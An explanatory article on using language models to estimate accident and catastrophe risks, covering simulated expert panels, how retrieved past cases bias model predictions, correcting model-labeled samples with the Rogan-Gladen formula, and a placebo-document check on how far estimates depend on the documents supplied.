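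Two estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.1 independent estimates, according to the formula for overlapping reports. Nobody has measured this correlation for the experts and the model, because nobody knows the true values.

Experts also disagree with each other. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study and an earlier study of malware development, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the malware study, two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points, so comparing it with that panel alone would overstate how closely it agrees with experts.

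Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. They first require a model to do well on similar questions with known answers and to respond to relevant information. In one test, they gave models the success rates of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked them to estimate the rate for an agent left off the list. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other agents. The estimates became much less accurate when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks.

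This is better evidence than agreement, but it doesn't settle the question about prominent cases, because public information about cyberattacks doesn't record every failure and success the way a benchmark does.

The repeated rounds can also spread a mistake. One question in the ransomware study came with two figures: 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the average payment by victims who pay, but four of the five invented experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. In the Claude panel, the remaining expert correctly started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. After receiving a summary of the others' answers, that expert lowered the estimate to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording clearer, all the invented experts started from the right figure.

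Five invented experts are a poor substitute for five real ones because they all share one model's knowledge and errors. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different invented experts on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same invented expert on different models differed by 4.8. After the second round, the gap between experts had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An analyst who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is will therefore learn more from adding a second model than from adding more invented experts.

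### Models that read past cases

In the cyber study, the model received benchmark tasks and baseline figures, but no collection of incident reports. Krys, one of the study's co-authors, writes that the team is working on adding incident trackers and other public evidence.

The clearest evidence of how past cases affect a model's risk estimates comes from medicine. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records of people with 11 types of cancer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, read a patient's discharge summary and predicted whether the patient would die within 90 days. In some versions of the task, it also read the summaries and outcomes of five earlier patients, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new patient.

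The table gives averages over the 11 cancers. On average, 16% of patients died. In the last column, 0.5 means the model was no better than chance at giving higher risks to the patients who died.

| What the model read | Predicted to die | Accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only, original wording | 69% | 46.9% | 0.828 |
| Summary only, wording matched to the prompts below | 36% | 75.1% | 0.858 |
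| Summary and five random patients | 18% | 82.7% | 0.809 |
| Summary and five similar patients | 18% | 82.8% | 0.818 |

The earlier cases brought the share of predicted deaths close to the true figure, but they made the model worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The improvement in accuracy is misleading, since a program that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time. Without any earlier cases, the model was right 86.5% of the time when the researchers used other patients' outcomes to adjust the cutoff for predicting death.

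The examples lowered the predicted risk here, whereas retrieved news raised forecasts in the study of small forecasting models. This is probably because these searches selected patients whether or not they had died, so most of the examples were survivors, whereas a search for accident reports finds cases where an accident happened.

Zhan and colleagues also found that the model's answers followed the number of deaths among the five examples. That number is a poor guide to the base rate. If 16% of patients die, five randomly chosen patients will include no deaths about 42% of the time. Some patients would then get a lower estimate than others only because of which examples the model read. This could explain why random examples made the ranking worse.

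The researchers shuffled the outcomes among the five similar patients to test whether the model learned anything from which patients had died. The ranking didn't get worse, so they found no sign that the model had learned from this. However, in 48% of cases all five patients had the same outcome, so shuffling changed nothing. The main comparisons always used five patients, so they don't show how the results would change with three or thirty.

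In industrial safety, Das and colleagues evaluated the Oak Ridge system by checking whether its searches found relevant documents and whether its reports were well written. In a test on five work plans, 92% of the top five documents found by the best search method were relevant. GPT-4 graded 20 reports and gave them 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness. The researchers didn't test whether varying the number of incident reports made the hazards look more serious. The relevance score can't be used to detect this effect, because a search that returns only similar accidents gets a perfect score even though it leaves out every job that went well.

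*RiskRAG* (2025) describes a system that writes reports on the risks of AI models, using 649 recorded incidents and the documentation that developers publish with their models. The incident database held 3,412 reports, about five per incident. In 96% of the documents with a risk section, that section was identical to another document's. A system that retrieved these texts without merging duplicates could easily give a model the same warning many times.

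### Counting instead of asking for a judgment

If the archive includes uneventful years, the analyst can draw a random sample of records, have the model label each one as showing an accident or not, and calculate the accident rate from the labels instead of asking the model to judge it. Because the model reads one record at a time, it can't lose count or give too much weight to a vivid case elsewhere in the sample.

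*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Labeling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The system's estimates correlate only weakly with the number of violations users report, which is a good reason not to estimate accident rates from the number of accident reports.

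The model will mislabel some records, but the analyst can correct for this by measuring how often it does so. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of true cases that the model labels positive, and f the share of other records that it wrongly labels positive. The share of all records labeled positive is then:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

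θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the model labels 3% of the records as accidents, and checks show that it correctly identifies 90% of true accidents and wrongly labels 2% of the other records as accidents. The corrected accident rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%.

A sample of 10,000 records would then contain about 114 true accidents, and the model would find 102 of them. It would also wrongly label about 198 of the other 9,886 records as accidents, so about two-thirds of its 300 positive labels would be mistakes.

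False positives matter most when the event is rare, because there are so many uneventful records to mislabel. Dobi and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.1%, the same as the analyst's original estimate for the chemical plant. Even if the model wrongly labels only 0.1% of the other records, about half of its positive labels will be false.

The corrected accident rate is only as accurate as the measured error rates. If the 2% in the example came from checking 1,000 accident-free records, its margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points, and the corrected rate could be from 0.2% to 2.1%. With 10,000 checked records, the range would narrow to 0.8% to 1.4%. These ranges leave out other sources of error, such as random variation in which records were sampled.

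*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors in r and f are especially damaging when r − f is small, because the correction divides by that difference. If the difference is 0.2, for instance, dividing by it makes an error in the numerator five times as large.

The analyst should measure r and f on records drawn the same way as the main sample, since a set of easy or famous cases would make the model look too accurate. The analyst also needs to measure them again after switching models, because without a new correction, a difference between the models could look like a change in risk. In one of Pinterest's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more.

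Sampling rare events can require many labels. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 records contains only about ten accidents. Pinterest reduces this problem by making risky-looking content more likely to be selected, then giving it less weight in the calculation. With this method, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. An analyst could do the same with an accident search. If records that match the search are ten times as likely to enter the sample, each should count one-tenth as much. The other records must still have some chance of selection, or the sample would again contain only matching records.

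Even a perfect count gives only the average accident rate in the archive. That rate will be too low if plants conceal accidents, and it doesn't show how one plant differs from the rest. The analyst can still use it as a starting estimate and then adjust for the equipment and history of the plant being assessed.

### A check for estimates that rely on judgment

Many archives contain only accident reports, so the analyst may have to ask the model for a judgment after all. The analyst can test how much that judgment depends on the documents. The check below uses 30 accident reports from one search and 30 placebo documents of similar length, such as balanced articles about chemical plants. It repeats each prompt 20 times to average out random differences between runs.

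| Comparison | What it isolates | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| No documents against 3, 10 and 30 accident reports | The total effect of adding reports | 80 |
| 3, 10 and 30 reports against equal numbers of placebos | The effect of the accidents, apart from added text | 60 |
| 30 reports against 3 reports and 27 placebos | The effect of more accidents in a prompt of the same length | 20 |
| 30 reports in one fixed order against 20 shuffled orders | The effect of order | 20 |

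The sets of 3 and 10 should be picked at random from the 30 reports, because the top search results would also match the query more closely. All the prompts should be worded identically except for the documents. In the cancer study, changing the wording alone lowered the share of patients predicted to die from 69% to 36%, a larger change than adding examples made.

A study of sea-level rise shows why placebos are needed. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the study with recent ice-sheet measurements added to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The measurements may justify the lower estimates, but without a placebo we can't tell how much of the drop came from the measurements' content. A person should also read the placebos to make sure they don't hint at danger.

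Suppose the model's median risk estimate is 0.1% with no documents, 0.2% with 30 placebo documents and 1% with 30 accident reports. The added text would then double the estimate, and the accident content would raise it another fivefold. The analyst should check whether something in the reports justifies the fivefold increase, such as a faulty valve that the plant being assessed also has. If nothing does, and the prompt explained how the search selected the reports, the fivefold increase is an error.

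If the median with 3 reports and 27 placebos is also close to 1%, a few accidents are enough to cause the increase. If it is close to 0.2%, the number of accidents matters. To test for an effect of order, the analyst can check whether the estimates vary more across the shuffled prompts than across repeats of the same prompt.

The analyst should then report that the estimate ranged from 0.1% to 1% depending on the documents. The true risk could lie outside this range, which isn't a confidence interval. A narrow range wouldn't prove the estimate right either, since a model that always answered 1% would show no variation at all. Repeating the check with a second model would give some protection against errors that don't depend on the documents.

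The 180 calls would cost around $26, based on the roughly $530 that Lorenz and Fritz paid for 3,715 calls. Finding or writing 30 suitable placebos will probably cost more, because it takes a person's time. An analyst in a hurry could start by comparing no documents, 30 reports and 30 placebos, which takes 60 calls. If the plant needs the same safety measures at both ends of the resulting range, the analyst may not need to go further.

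### Hazards without a base rate

Ignoring accident reports whenever they come from a search would also be a mistake. A new hazard has no established base rate, and the first few reports may be the only evidence that it exists. In that case, an average accident rate calculated from older plants could be far too low.

The number of reports can also be informative if the archive is complete. Suppose 200 plants have installed a new type of battery, and the archive records every fire in their first year. One fire is only about 1.7 times as probable at a yearly rate of 1% as at 0.1%, but three separate fires are about 170 times as probable. A model that did not raise its estimate after three reports would be making a serious error.

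The calculation requires knowing that there are 200 plants and that they report their fires. For a hazard nobody has experienced, such information may be missing. Murray and colleagues point out that if no amateurs currently attack uranium-processing plants, the numbers of attackers and attempts both start at zero. Multiplying zero by any estimate of how much AI helps gives zero, so someone has to choose new starting figures. They add that entirely new threats would need a different method.

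*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Past records would be little help in telling which figure is right. Fifty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 86% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

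In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that analysts have ways to handle uncertainty about AI catastrophes, which also lack a track record, other than asking experts for probabilities. For the chemical plant, one simple option is to work out how high the risk would have to be to change a decision. If an inspection costs $1,000 and would prevent a $10 million accident, it is worth doing when the chance of that accident is above 0.01%. The analyst should therefore order it whether the model's estimate is 0.1% or 1%.
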